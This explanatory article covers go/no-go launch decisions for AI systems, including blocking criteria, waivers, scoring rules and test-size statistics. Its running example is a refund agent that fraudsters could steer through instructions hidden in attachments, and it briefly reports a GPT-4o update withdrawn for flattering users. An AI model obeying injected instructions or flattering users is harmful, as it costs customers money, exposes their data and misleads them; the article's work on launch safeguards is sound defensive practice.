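# Go/no-go launch decisions for AI systems: blocking criteria, conditional approval and reporting to boards

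## What is a go/no-go decision, and what can its outcome be?

A go/no-go decision is a recorded decision, made at a set point, on whether a system may go live. Rocket launches are the best-known case. Manufacturers make the same kind of decision about new products, and government agencies make it about computer systems. Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) now make it about systems that answer customers, write software and spend money.

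Placing the decision point before launch has practical advantages. The National Bureau of Standards, in its *Guideline for Computer Security Certification and Accreditation* (1983), advised US agencies that it is easier to keep a badly flawed system out of service than to remove it later. People resist changes to a system they already use. Repairs also cost more once the system is running, by some estimates at least thirty times more. After years without a known attack, it is hard to persuade anyone to fix even a major flaw.

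Suppose an insurer wants to put an AI agent on its customer-service mailbox. The agent is a program built around a large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text to produce text of its own. It reads customers' emails and attachments, writes replies, and can issue refunds of up to 500 dollars. The insurer rents the model from an AI company, and its own engineers wrote the rest of the program. The agent might pay someone who is owed nothing, refuse someone who is owed money, or send one customer's details to another. It might also follow an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in an attachment, which is called prompt injection. So the insurer has a rule that no hidden instruction may trigger a refund.

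### Five outcomes

| Outcome | Meaning | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Go | The system may launch as proposed | The agent passes its tests and serves every customer |
| Conditional approval | The system may launch within stated limits, or provided that someone completes named tasks | The agent launches with attachments switched off |
| Hold | The approver wants more evidence first | Nobody has yet tested scanned documents, so the launch waits |
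| No-go | The system may not launch in its present form | Hidden instructions work even in plain emails, and the engineers have no fix |
| Launch under a waiver | The system launches although it fails a criterion | The agent reads attachments and fails the rule, and a named executive signs for the risk |

A blocking criterion is a requirement that stops the launch if it isn't met, however good the other results are. For example, quick, polite replies would not make up for an agent that pays fraudsters. The Product Development and Management Association's *Gates Types and Their Components* describes a similar idea in product development. It calls a decision point "rigid" if a project must pass every necessary criterion to continue, and "permeable" if a few tasks, often slow ones, can go ahead before the project has passed everything.

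A hold and a no-go both keep the system off on launch day, but a hold means that evidence is missing, while a no-go means that the evidence is available and unfavourable. NASA's *Getting to Yes* (2013) describes a hold. NASA had planned a shuttle launch for 19 February, and when it met on 3 February to review readiness, there was an unresolved question about the shuttle's flow-control valves. Only twelve flight-certified valves existed, and NASA could not buy new ones because nobody had manufactured the part in years. The engineering and safety organisations felt that significant work remained before anyone could make a sound case for flying. The people who wanted to launch had to make that case, and nobody had to prove that the valves would fail.

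Conditions and waivers are easier to confuse, because both can put a system with a known problem into service. A condition is a limit or a task, with an owner, a date, a test of completion and a consequence if the owner does not meet it on time. A waiver is a recorded decision to launch although the system does not meet a criterion. Switching attachments off is a condition that keeps the refund agent within the insurer's rule, because the agent cannot follow instructions hidden in attachments it does not read. Launching with attachments on needs a waiver, and a promise to repair the agent later does not change that. If the agent starts reading attachments today and the engineers deliver a filter in sixty days, the insurer has given itself a sixty-day waiver, even if it records the decision as a condition.

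NASA defines a waiver in much the same way, as a documented authorisation that intentionally releases a project from a requirement. It also makes waivers difficult to get. Under NASA's *Waivers and Deviations to Technical Requirements and Standards* (2021), a procedure that one of its centres used until December 2025, a project manager could not grant a waiver alone. The approvers included the chief of the branch responsible for the requirement and the centre's chief engineer, and two safety officials also had to sign if the waiver affected safety. NASA's *Waiver Process* has a separate category for permanent relief, the exception, which covers only requirements that do not apply to the project at all, not those that are "too hard, expensive, or time consuming" to meet. NASA strongly discourages general waivers that last until the end of a long project.

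### Builder, reviewer and approver

The builder makes the system, the reviewer tests it and judges the results, and the approver has the authority to allow or refuse the launch. The National Bureau of Standards separated reviewing from approving more than forty years ago. It used "certification" to mean a technical evaluation of how well a system met its security requirements, which produced an opinion rather than a guarantee. It used "accreditation" to mean management's permission to operate the system. The manager who gave that permission weighed the agency's need for the system against the residual risk, the risk that remained after all safeguards were in place.

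The Bureau required approvers to have control over resources, because someone who cannot pay for a repair cannot realistically take responsibility for the decision. More sensitive systems needed more senior approvers. The Bureau called for reviewers to be as independent of the system as possible, but conceded that full independence was often unworkable and that a system's own programmers usually know its flaws best. Auditors could help with the technical evaluation but could not approve the system, since that would compromise their independence.

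At the insurer, engineers build the refund agent, and security and risk staff who wrote none of it test it. The approver might be the executive in charge of customer service, who can pay for a delay. That executive probably also has a target that the agent would help to meet, which is a reason to want a second signature from someone without such a target.

### Where the practice comes from

NASA's directive *Launch Services Program Pre-Launch Readiness Reviews* (2005, renewed in April 2025) sets out a series of reviews for launches that the agency buys from commercial companies. The first review of the rocket takes place 30 to 60 days before launch, a flight readiness review 3 to 12 days before, and a launch readiness review no later than the day before. The later reviews close out actions left over from the earlier ones, and the responsible officials sign a Certificate of Flight Readiness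 at the end of the last one. About five minutes before launch, the launch manager polls the team, and everyone polled must answer "go". Once the final countdown has begun, nobody can waive a mandatory constraint.

NASA's technical authorities, specialists who oversee a project from outside it, are among the people who sign and answer. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* traces the arrangement to the board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia. In addition to the reviews, NASA sets limits called launch commit criteria in advance, so that nobody has to invent them on the day. The set for lightning alone has twelve points, according to Engadget's *How NASA knows when it's a 'go' for launch*. None of this is foolproof. In 1986, Challenger launched despite warnings about the cold from a contractor's engineers.

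The launch of Artemis II, the first crewed flight to the Moon in more than fifty years, involved most of these parts. Teams polled "go" at the flight readiness review in March 2026 while they still had work to finish before moving the rocket to the pad, as 256Today reported in *NASA officials say Artemis II remains on track for April launch*. NASA's *Artemis II Launch Day Updates* (2026) record the events of 1 April. At 5 p.m. there was a problem with communication to the flight termination system, which lets people on the ground destroy a rocket that veers off course. Without assurance that the system would work, the launch was a no-go. Engineers devised and ran a test of the system, and by 5:15 NASA had reported the problem solved. Engineers also saw an odd temperature reading from a battery, but they judged that the sensor was probably at fault and let the countdown continue. The poll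 at 6:22 was unanimous, and the rocket left at 6:35. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 2* (2026) reported that mission managers held another poll on the second day of the flight, before they sent the crew towards the Moon.

The best-known method for making go/no-go decisions in business is Stage-Gate, which the management scholar Robert Cooper developed from interviews with successful product teams. Cooper writes in *The Evolution of StageGate* that the method grew from a General Electric manager's remark that developing a product amounts to gathering information to reduce uncertainty. A project passes through five stages of work, each preceded by a gate where senior managers judge the team's work against criteria for readiness and business value. Cooper (2026), in *Stage-Gate®*, lists the usual outcomes as Go, Kill, Hold and Recycle, which sends the work back. A Go comes with a budget, people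 and the date of the next gate. Dőry's textbook account adds a fifth outcome, conditional launch.

Cooper has since moved towards that fifth outcome. In *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, Cooper and Zhao (2026) complain that gates have become rituals, for which teams polish slides when they could be testing products. They point out that only 30 percent of the projects that firms approve for development succeed in the market. They propose that managers ask whether there is a good reason not to proceed and, if there is none, give a "Conditional Go" and learn from what happens. The 30 percent figure is weaker support than it looks, because it isn't compared with the rate at firms without gates. More importantly, the proposal reverses NASA's burden of proof. This seems reasonable when a firm would lose some money on a wrong "go" and learn from it, but much less so when the decision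 harms customers or can't be undone.

The practice of giving signed permission comes from government computing. Under the National Bureau of Standards' 1983 guideline, an approver who was dissatisfied with a report on a system had several options short of a ban. The most common, according to the Bureau, was to withhold approval until the builders had made corrections. The approver could also remove a vulnerable function, restrict the system to less sensitive data, or grant conditional approval for a "shakedown" period. The US government withdrew the guideline in 2005. Federal agencies now follow the *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) from NIST, the Bureau's successor, under which a senior official authorises a system to operate for a limited period and on stated terms.

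### Why AI systems are harder to approve

These methods were developed for machines and conventional software. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) argue that the methods suit AI poorly. They write about military systems and use the example of the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (system proven in real operation). An AI system can reach level 7, a prototype working in its intended environment, and still fail on inputs unlike the data it learned from. Mechanical systems typically fail in predictable, repeatable ways, whereas AI failures depend on context and are hard to anticipate. Browne and Bailey argue from the nature of the technology and present no record of approvals that went wrong, but their reasoning extends easily to the refund agent.

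A language model usually picks each next word by a weighted random draw, so an agent built on one can answer the same email with a refund on Monday and a refusal on Tuesday. A single passed test shows that the agent can behave well, but the approver also needs to know how often it does.

The tests also cover only a tiny share of what the agent will meet. Customers can write anything, in any language, and attach any document. Fraudsters will look for the cases the testers missed.

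The system also changes after the decision. The 1983 guideline dealt with changes by size. A major change went back to the original approver for a full review, while a minor one, confined to a single part of the security software, needed only routine checks. A language model isn't divided into separate parts like this, so a modest round of retraining can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. The company that supplies the model may also retrain it without asking the insurer. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, in *Statement 35*, tells government agencies to check the whole system before deployment, including the model and data as well as the code. It also wants them to understand what automatic model updates imply and whether they can switch them off.

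Finally, some launches are irreversible. A model's weights are the numbers set by training, and anyone with a copy of them has the model. If a developer publishes the weights for download, there will soon be copies on computers it does not control. It cannot repair or recall those copies, and it has no equivalent of the flight termination system that can destroy a rocket after launch.

### Two settings

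A developer that releases a general model and an organisation that puts one system into use both take go/no-go decisions, but they know different things. The developer knows how it trained the model and can test it at length. It cannot list what people will do with the model, so its reviewers have to ask what anyone could do with it, including someone who wants to cause serious harm. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can watch for misuse and restrict access after launch.

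The insurer is in nearly the opposite position. It knows the task, the customers and the most that a single refund can cost, and it can switch off attachments in an afternoon, but it knows little about how the model came to behave as it does. Advice on ordinary software launches remains useful for such organisations. The US General Services Administration's *Assess Readiness for Go-Live* recommends that agencies set measurable criteria at the start, plan in advance for a no-go or a rollback, and document the decision. The Digital Transformation Agency requires a phased roll-out, for instance to a subset of users first. This is a staged release, a launch that begins small and widens as evidence comes in.

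The insurer still has to make its own decision after the developer's "go", because a model can be fit for public release but unfit to pay out 500 dollars at a time on the basis of an email. NIST's "authorization to use" covers a similar relationship between organisations. The customer may rely on the provider's evidence instead of repeating all the work, but it must review that evidence, ask for more if it falls short, and accept the risk of its own use.

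## Which findings should block a launch?

Few of the things the insurer's reviewers measure should be blocking criteria. If replies take four seconds instead of the target three, the insurer can weigh the delay against whatever the agent does well. But harms like leaking one customer's details to another should block a launch, because nobody can take the details back, and quick replies to other customers don't make up for the harm to the one whose details got out.

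### Kinds of criteria

An absolute limit is a rule that something must not happen even once in testing, such as a support agent asking a customer for a password. Such a limit is easy to state, but finding no violations means little if the testers hardly tried to cause one.

A rule against worsening compares the new version with the one in service. Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, estimate the probability that the new version's true pass rate is more than three percentage points below the old one's. They block the release if that probability reaches 0.8 and send it to a person if it reaches 0.5. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes two similar rules for self-driving cars. One requires a new system to be at least as good overall as existing ones, and the other requires less risk than a human-driven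 vehicle. The second is useful for a first launch, when there is no earlier version to compare. Small losses can still add up under a rule against worsening. With a three-point allowance, five releases that each lose two points could all pass, leaving the agent ten points worse, so it makes sense to compare each release with an early version as well.

Some criteria require a particular safeguard to be in place and working, and frontier developers tie these requirements to capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked down one developer because its framework committed it to a review before external deployment, but not clearly to a hold if the safeguards fell short. A requirement like that isn't a blocking criterion because it doesn't specify what happens when the system fails it.

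Operational readiness concerns the organisation more than the system. The refund agent could pass every test and still be unfit to launch because nobody is responsible for it, monitors it, or knows how to switch it off outside working hours. Legal prohibitions are the simplest blocking criteria to apply, because no test result makes a forbidden use lawful. The insurer should check for them before paying for testing.

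No list of blocking findings covers everything. OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and only then promised to treat problems with a model's general behaviour as launch-blocking, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*.

### A weighted score

Once an organisation has its criteria, it needs a rule for combining them. A weighted score multiplies each result by its importance and adds up the products. Maiorano (2026), in *LLM Readiness Harness*, uses this version for applications built on language models:

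$$R = \frac{\sum_{i \in P} w_i m_i}{\sum_{i \in P} w_i}$$

Each result $m_i$ lies between 0 and 1, $w_i$ is its weight, and $P$ is the set of results that the test run produced. The "risk-first" weighting gives 0.25 to compliance with policy, 0.20 to faithfulness to source documents, 0.15 each to task completion, document retrieval and response time, and 0.10 to cost.

An agent that broke policy in every test and did everything else perfectly would score 0.75. If nobody measured policy compliance, the term would drop out of both sums and the same agent would score 1. Maiorano guards against both problems by listing missing results beside the score and by failing any release that violates policy, whatever it scores. To test this release gate, Maiorano removed key safety instructions from a ticket-handling system. Policy compliance fell by 97 percentage points on one set of tickets and 93 on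 another, and the gate rejected the altered system both times. This shows that the gate catches a gross failure, but a leak in one email out of two hundred is much harder to catch.

The simplest score gives every test the same weight. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) propose a certificate based on such a score. An agent that passes at least 95 percent of its test scenarios is "Approved". Between 80 and 95 percent, it is "Conditional", and an authorised person must review it before launch. Below 80 percent, it is "Rejected".

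This gate is only a proposed design. Tuan and Sanyal call the cut-offs illustrative and have not calibrated them against real incidents, and no agent in their pilot reached 95 percent. They tested only a way of writing the scenarios, in which a language model works from a structured description of an industry's rules. The resulting tests covered 48 percent of 125 regulatory requirements, against 33 percent for tests built around invented user types. The advantage over simply asking the model for scenarios was not statistically significant after correction. In the main pilot, the tests caught only 40 percent of the faults the researchers had planted in agents, the lowest share of the four methods compared. A high pass rate on such tests would not show whether an agent follows the rules they don't cover.

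Tuan and Sanyal also describe a case that counts against their cut-offs. In a trial at a Vietnamese bank, an agent screening new customers for money laundering handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a badly configured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. That pass rate of about 93 percent would earn a "Conditional", but the bank is legally liable for a missed match, however many other customers the agent screens correctly.

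### A list in which every item must pass

The opposite approach allows no trading between items. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes scoring a deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, externality (harm to third parties), control and auditability, and approving it only if

$$\min(R, A, E, C, T) \geq \tau$$

where $\tau$ stands for the thresholds set for that use and country. For this to work, a high mark for risk has to mean that the risk is low. In safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also clear the threshold. Saparning would allow a weighted score for low-risk administrative systems, and provides for approval with conditions. The scheme is a proposal.

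In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, Maiorano (2026), who also wrote the readiness harness, applied five thresholds to 38 test runs of an internal marketing assistant over four weeks. The assistant had to complete 80 percent of tasks, keep track of the conversation in 90 percent of research exchanges, pass 95 percent of safety tests, cite sources in 80 percent of the answers that needed them, and give 95 percent of its replies within 15 seconds. A narrow miss meant a hold, and a result below 70 percent of any threshold meant rejection.

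The gate passed 36 runs and rejected two, both because the assistant had cited sources in only half of the answers that needed them. Conventional software tests would have passed both. Removing the safety threshold would not have changed any of the 38 decisions. Since the assistant was still in staging, the study cannot show how the approved versions would have behaved with customers.

A list like this can block a launch for a trivial reason. In one late run, the assistant's response time was 14.6 seconds, so another half-second would have blocked the release just as a slightly low safety score would. Long lists also reject good systems by chance. A sound system with a 95 percent chance of passing each of twenty independent checks will pass all twenty only 36 percent of the time.

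Medical exams that require a pass in every part can fail candidates who do well overall. *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* reports an exam in which 13 trainee surgeons worked through eight simulated procedures. Nine passed on their total score, including all seven senior trainees, but only one passed every station. *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* notes that educators often want a pass in every part, although scoring by the total tends to be more reliable. An exam is a loose analogy for a software launch, but in both, each added requirement is another chance to fail, which is a good reason to keep the list of blocking findings short.

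### A mixed rule

A mixed rule has a short list of blocking criteria and scores everything else. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026) writes it as

$$\text{Accept} = (g_1 \wedge g_2 \wedge \dots \wedge g_k) \wedge (q \geq \theta)$$

Each $g$ is a criterion that the release either meets or fails, $q$ is the quality score, and $\theta$ is the minimum score. The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", so a release that fails even one criterion is rejected, whatever its score.

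The AGO gate of Zeloni and colleagues is a more detailed version, for assistants that answer questions from a company's documents. The organisation marks each metric "observe", "review" or "block". Separately, there is a fixed set $C$ of critical findings, which includes exposed personal data, leaked secrets, prompt injection, forbidden phrases and missing or wrong source documents. For a test case $x$, let $M(x)$ be all the metric results, $F(x)$ the failed ones and $\mu(m)$ the marking of metric $m$. The decision is the first line that applies:

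$$
\text{dec}(x)=\begin{cases}
\text{not evaluable} & \text{if } M(x) \text{ is empty}\\
\text{block} & \text{if any } m \in F(x) \text{ has } \mu(m)=\text{block, or is in } C\\
\text{manual review} & \text{if any } m \in F(x) \text{ has } \mu(m)=\text{review}\\
\text{promote} & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

A single blocking case stops the whole release. If an engineer marks exposed personal data as "observe" by mistake, the fixed set of blocking findings overrides the marking and the release still stops.

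Zeloni and colleagues use AGO in consulting work, but their published tests do not cover its override for critical findings. They did simulate the comparison between versions. When the new version was truly five points worse, the stricter of two settings let it through in 22 to 35 percent of trials, depending on the number of tests, while a plain comparison of pass rates let it through in 29 to 42 percent. But AGO also blocked 24 to 49 percent of unchanged versions or sent them to review.

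They also tested language models as judges of whether an answer was faithful to its sources. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a stronger model scored 0.78 and a cheap one 0.60, though the cheap model's explanations looked plausible. A metric that depends on such a judge should not block a launch, and AGO keeps it at "review" until the organisation has checked the judge against human labels.

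Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, combines a score with a cap. The score covers the agent's behaviour in tests ($E$), the quality of its instructions and other context ($Q$), compliance ($C$) and governance ($G$), which includes ownership, monitoring and rollback. Each runs from 0 to 100, and with equal weights the total is a geometric mean:

$$\text{raw score} = (E \times Q \times C \times G)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{final score} = \min(\text{raw score}, \text{cap})$$

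The cap is 64 if the agent triggers a hard block and 100 otherwise. Any of eight conditions triggers one:

- a prohibited use
- a critical safety failure
- too little resistance to hallucination, meaning invented facts
- a breach of the rules on using tools
- a critical technical finding
- missing evidence of mandatory compliance
- an unresolved governance finding
- too little capability for the risk level of the use

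An agent with a hard block is "Blocked". Otherwise it is "Not ready" below 65, "Ready with caveats" from 65 and "Ready" from 85.

A weak result lowers a geometric mean more than it lowers an ordinary average, but not enough to make the cap unnecessary. An agent with 99 in three areas and 20 in governance would score 66, which is "Ready with caveats".

Bousetouane tested twelve agents, one for each combination of three models, two industries, and weak or strong instructions and controls. Each was scored on one set of adversarial tests and then given a new set. The six weakly controlled agents were all "Blocked", and all failed the second set. The three "Ready" agents passed. Two of the three "Ready with caveats" agents failed, which counts against the middle band, though three agents are very few. Bousetouane reports that the cap slightly improved the index's predictions, but in the published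 scores every blocked agent was already below 64, so the cap changed nothing. Bousetouane is affiliated with the company behind the index.

Launch criteria also need a rule for missing evidence. Bousetouane caps the score until the evidence arrives, while AGO never promotes a release with missing evidence. *AgentAssay* (2026) sends inconclusive results to a person, on the grounds that teams may reasonably accept some of them.

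### The refund agent under each rule

Suppose the insurer runs 2,000 tests on its refund agent, 400 of them with malicious attachments. The agent passes 1,940, or 97 percent. Most of the failures are clumsy or slow replies, but in two of the attachment tests the agent discloses another customer's data.

| Rule | How it treats the two leaks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tuan and Sanyal's cut-offs | 97% overall, against a cut-off of 95% | Approved |
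| Maiorano's safety threshold | 398 of 400 attachment tests passed, or 99.5%, against 95% | Passes this item |
| Mixed rule with "no disclosure" as a criterion | The criterion fails, so the score is irrelevant | Blocked |
| Zeloni and colleagues' AGO gate | Exposed personal data is a critical finding | Blocked |
| Bousetouane's index | A critical safety failure caps the score at 64 | Blocked |

The two leaks lower the average by only 0.1 percentage points. Even an agent that leaked data in all 400 attachment tests and passed everything else would average 80 percent, enough for a "Conditional". Requiring every item on a list to pass does not help if an item is itself an average, because a 95 percent safety threshold allows 20 leaks in 400 tests.

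If one email in two hundred causes a leak, a fraudster who sends two hundred in an afternoon can expect about one leak. The insurer could launch with attachments switched off, or wait for a repair and then decide how many clean tests are enough.

### Waymo's criteria

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published the twelve criteria it uses to approve new releases of its driving system. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets them out. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) explains that the company applies them before it makes safety-relevant software updates, enters new areas or changes vehicles.

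| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards in the vehicle, its driving and its operation, and the fixes for them |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack would be, and how harmful |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its checks, and the risk from those that haven't |
| Collision avoidance | Performance against a reference driver when other road users cause a conflict |
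| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, against human drivers and earlier releases |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stopping, stranding and slowing |
| Rules of the road | Compliance in set scenarios and in actual or simulated driving |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Performance in situations that could cause serious injury |
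| Conservative severity estimates | Progress on bugs, each rated by its worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Progress on risks that remain above "very low", within time limits |
| Field safety | Monitoring of the fleet, and the ability to suspend service |

Senior staff at Waymo weigh the twelve results together instead of using any of the three decision rules above, because, Favarò and colleagues write, nobody can yet add up such different risks into one number. No criterion formally outranks another, and a single failed indicator seldom decides the outcome. But according to a footnote, single events have blocked entire deployments. Waymo evidently has blocking findings, then, but it hasn't published a list of them. The paper also omits Waymo's numerical targets, so an outsider cannot tell which release would fail.

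The approval also limits which driving conditions the release may handle, how quickly it spreads through the fleet, and how many miles it may drive in each city. Specialists responsible for each method recommend the targets, a committee of senior leaders reviews them, and a Safety Board approves both the targets and the release. Waymo often uses new criteria only for information at first and gives them a formal role later, which gives it time to learn whether a measurement is reliable before a launch depends on it.

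### Redefining the test

A fair objection to strict blocks is that they give people with a deadline a reason to change the test. The insurer's team might decide that a first name alone isn't customer data, or that no real fraudster would send attachments as odd as the two that worked. People can make such arguments in good faith, which makes the problem hard to police.

Maiorano's marketing assistant is a milder example. Before the study, the assistant completed 92 to 95 percent of its tasks, and Maiorano set the threshold at 80 percent to leave room for development and harder tests. The tests did get harder, growing from 59 scenarios to as many as 133, and the success rate fell slightly. But a threshold well below current performance can only detect a large drop, so passing it doesn't show that current performance is good enough.

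Replacing strict blocks with a weighted score would not remove the temptation to adjust the criteria, because a score has even more to adjust and a changed weight is easier to overlook than a deleted rule. In Maiorano's harness, policy compliance has a weight of 0.25 under the "risk-first" setting and 0.15 under the one that favours response time. Switching to the latter would raise the score of the agent that always breaks policy from 0.75 to 0.85, with no change to the tests.

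A better protection is to set the rule before the results come in and make any later changes visible. Waymo confirms its targets before each evaluation. AGO stores a digital fingerprint of the test set and the thresholds with every decision, so a reviewer can see whether either has changed. *Beyond Object Validation* has a second program recompute the decision from the evidence, without using the first program's decision code. Management can still approve an easier test, but these measures leave a record of the change. Signing a waiver is more honest than making the test easier. An executive who wants to launch despite the two leaks can sign for them, and the next version still has to take the same test.

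## How much testing does a launch threshold need?

Suppose the insurer's engineers try to repair the leak, then run 400 new attachment tests in which the agent discloses nothing. The repair could still have had no effect. The old version leaked in two tests out of 400, and an agent with a true leak rate of 1 in 200 would get through 400 tests without a leak about 13 percent of the time.

### Two errors

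An approver who relies on test results can approve a bad system or refuse a good one. Quality engineers call the chance of the first error the consumer's risk and the chance of the second the producer's risk. A stricter threshold lowers the consumer's risk but raises the producer's, so lowering both takes more testing.

*Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, Truett's guide for US military testers, describes a test with a single limit, a maximum failure rate of 10 percent. A system passes if it fails at most once in 50 runs. A system exactly at the limit passes about 3 percent of the time, but a system that fails in 5 percent of runs, half the limit, still passes only 28 percent of the time.

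Truett recommends choosing two failure rates, one at which a system should usually pass the test and one at which it should usually fail. With a 10 percent risk of the wrong result at each rate, telling a 10 percent failure rate from 20 percent takes 86 runs, and telling it from 15 percent takes 288. The number of runs grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the two rates, a classical result that *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) applies to AI systems.

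### The zero-failure rule

The simplest test allows no failures at all. Suppose the insurer wants to show that the agent leaks data on fewer than a fraction $p$ of malicious attachments. If the true rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, each run is clean with probability $1-p$, and $n$ runs in a row are clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The insurer wants an agent that bad to pass no more than 5 percent of the time:

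$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly $-3$ and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

At 95 percent confidence, an agent at the limit would fail the test 95 times in 100. An agent that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95 percent chance of being within the limit, because that also depends on how likely that was before the test. Lower confidence requires fewer runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests AI controllers for simulated robots, needs about 45 runs without a failure to rule out a 1-in-20 failure rate at 90 percent confidence.

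By this rule, the insurer's 400 clean tests rule out only leak rates above about 1 in 134. If its limit is 1 in 1,000, it needs 2,995 clean tests, but that requirement can reject agents that meet the limit. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, would pass with probability $(1-0.0005)^{2995}$, or about 22 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of passing, an agent would need a true rate of about 1 in 13,400.

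*Reliability Test Planning for Mean Time Between Failures* (Kensler, 2014) illustrates the same problem with an imaginary military drone that must average 100 hours between failures. A popular rule of thumb is to test it for 300 hours and allow one failure. A drone that averages 200 hours between failures would pass this test only 56 percent of the time. To pass 80 percent of the time, it would have to average about 364 hours. Kensler points out that building such a reliable drone may cost more than the shorter test saves.

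Kensler's remedy is a longer test that allows some failures. The tester chooses the number of runs $n$ and the allowed failures $r$ so that a system at the unacceptable rate $p_0$ rarely passes and one at the good rate $p_1$ usually does. If $X$ is the number of failures, then for 95 percent confidence and an 80 percent chance of passing a good system:

$$P(X \le r \mid n, p_0) \le 0.05, \qquad P(X \le r \mid n, p_1) \ge 0.80$$

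For the refund agent, with $p_0$ at 1 in 1,000 and $p_1$ at 1 in 2,000, the smallest test that meets both conditions has about 19,400 runs and allows 12 failures. Smaller tests give the same protection against a bad agent but refuse more good ones:

| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance that a 1-in-2,000 agent passes | Chance that a 1-in-10,000 agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
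| 1 | about 4,700 | 31% | 92% |
| 5 | about 10,500 | 57% | over 99% |
| 12 | about 19,400 | 82% | over 99% |

The last column suggests a shorter test for an insurer whose engineers can make the agent much better than the limit, because such an agent would rarely fail a test that allows one failure. However, allowing failures is awkward when the failure is a leak of customer data, which the insurer treats as a blocking finding. The insurer can keep that rule and accept that it will sometimes refuse a good agent, or it can acknowledge that its real criterion is a very low leak rate. An agent that is only slightly better than required doesn't have a good chance of passing a short test that allows no failures.

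Earlier results can shorten a test. *Reliability Test Planning*, from the US Defense Department's operational test office (DOT&E), compares two plans that both allow one failure and a 10 percent risk of accepting a bad system. The plan that uses only new data takes 7,780 miles of driving and rejects 58 percent of good systems. The plan that also uses earlier data takes 2,940 miles and rejects 5 percent. DOT&E warns testers not to simply pool the old and new data, because the conditions may differ. The warning applies strongly to AI, since results from an earlier version of an agent are useful only if the current one behaves the same way.

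### When the result is inconclusive

An observed failure rate is only an estimate. For two leaks in 400 tests, the exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.06 percent to 1.8 percent, or from about 1 in 1,650 to 1 in 56. The agent's true leak rate could be below a limit of 1 in 1,000 or many times above it, so 400 tests would not be enough to tell whether it met that limit. The insurer's rule against disclosure blocks the launch either way.

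*AgentAssay*, a testing framework published in March 2026, runs an agent repeatedly and computes a confidence interval for its pass rate. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval is at or above the threshold, "fail" if the whole interval is below it, and "inconclusive" if the threshold falls inside the interval. With a threshold of 85 percent, an agent that passes 90 percent of its runs gets "inconclusive" after 50 runs, when the interval is roughly 79 to 96 percent, and again after 100. It gets a "pass" after 200, when the lower end of the interval rises above 85 percent.

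If the tester uses 95 percent intervals, an agent whose true pass rate is below the threshold has at most a 5 percent chance of a "pass". The proof uses an exact interval, but the software uses the Wilson interval, which is an approximation. The difference can matter when failures are rare. For two leaks in 400, the Wilson interval for the leak rate starts at about 0.14 percent, while the exact interval starts at 0.06 percent. If the limit is 0.1 percent, the software would return "fail", but the exact interval would give "inconclusive". An organisation should therefore choose the formula when it sets the threshold, before it sees any results.

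If a team configures its release software to treat an inconclusive result as only a warning, instead of sending it to a person, the 5 percent guarantee no longer holds. This also rewards teams for testing less, because a short test gives a wide interval. An agent that failed two of five tests would be "inconclusive" against the 85 percent threshold and would launch. In a go/no-go decision, an inconclusive result is a reason for a hold. An approver who launches anyway, when the criterion requires proof, is granting a waiver and should record it as one.

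*AgentAssay* puts a complex agent run on a leading model at 5 to 15 dollars, so 100 runs of each of 50 scenarios would cost 25,000 to 75,000 dollars. It reduces this cost with sequential testing. After each run, the software updates a running total of how much better the results fit a bad agent than a good one, and it stops testing when the total crosses an upper or lower limit set in advance. In experiments with four models, this cut the average test from 100 runs to 22.

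That figure is close to a best case, because the agents passed every run and the evidence accumulated as fast as it could. *AgentAssay* calculates that an agent right at a 90 percent threshold would need about 52 runs on average, compared with 109 for a fixed test. Since no pass rate fell, the experiments didn't show whether the shorter test catches an agent that has got worse. The test also has a margin, so with a threshold of 90 percent and a margin of ten points, it limits the chance of passing an agent whose true rate is 80 percent, but not one at 85 percent.

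*AgentAssay* also reports a 100 percent saving from analysing stored records of earlier runs instead of doing new runs. Stored records can't show how a new version behaves, as the paper acknowledges, so this saving is irrelevant to most launch decisions. The paper recommends that teams short of money use tests with a fixed number of runs for release gates.

### Limits of pre-launch tests

The formulas assume that the test cases are a random sample of what the agent will meet, but the insurer's attachments are just the ones its testers thought of. If they wrote 20 attachments with 20 wordings of each, they have 400 tests but far fewer than 400 independent pieces of evidence.

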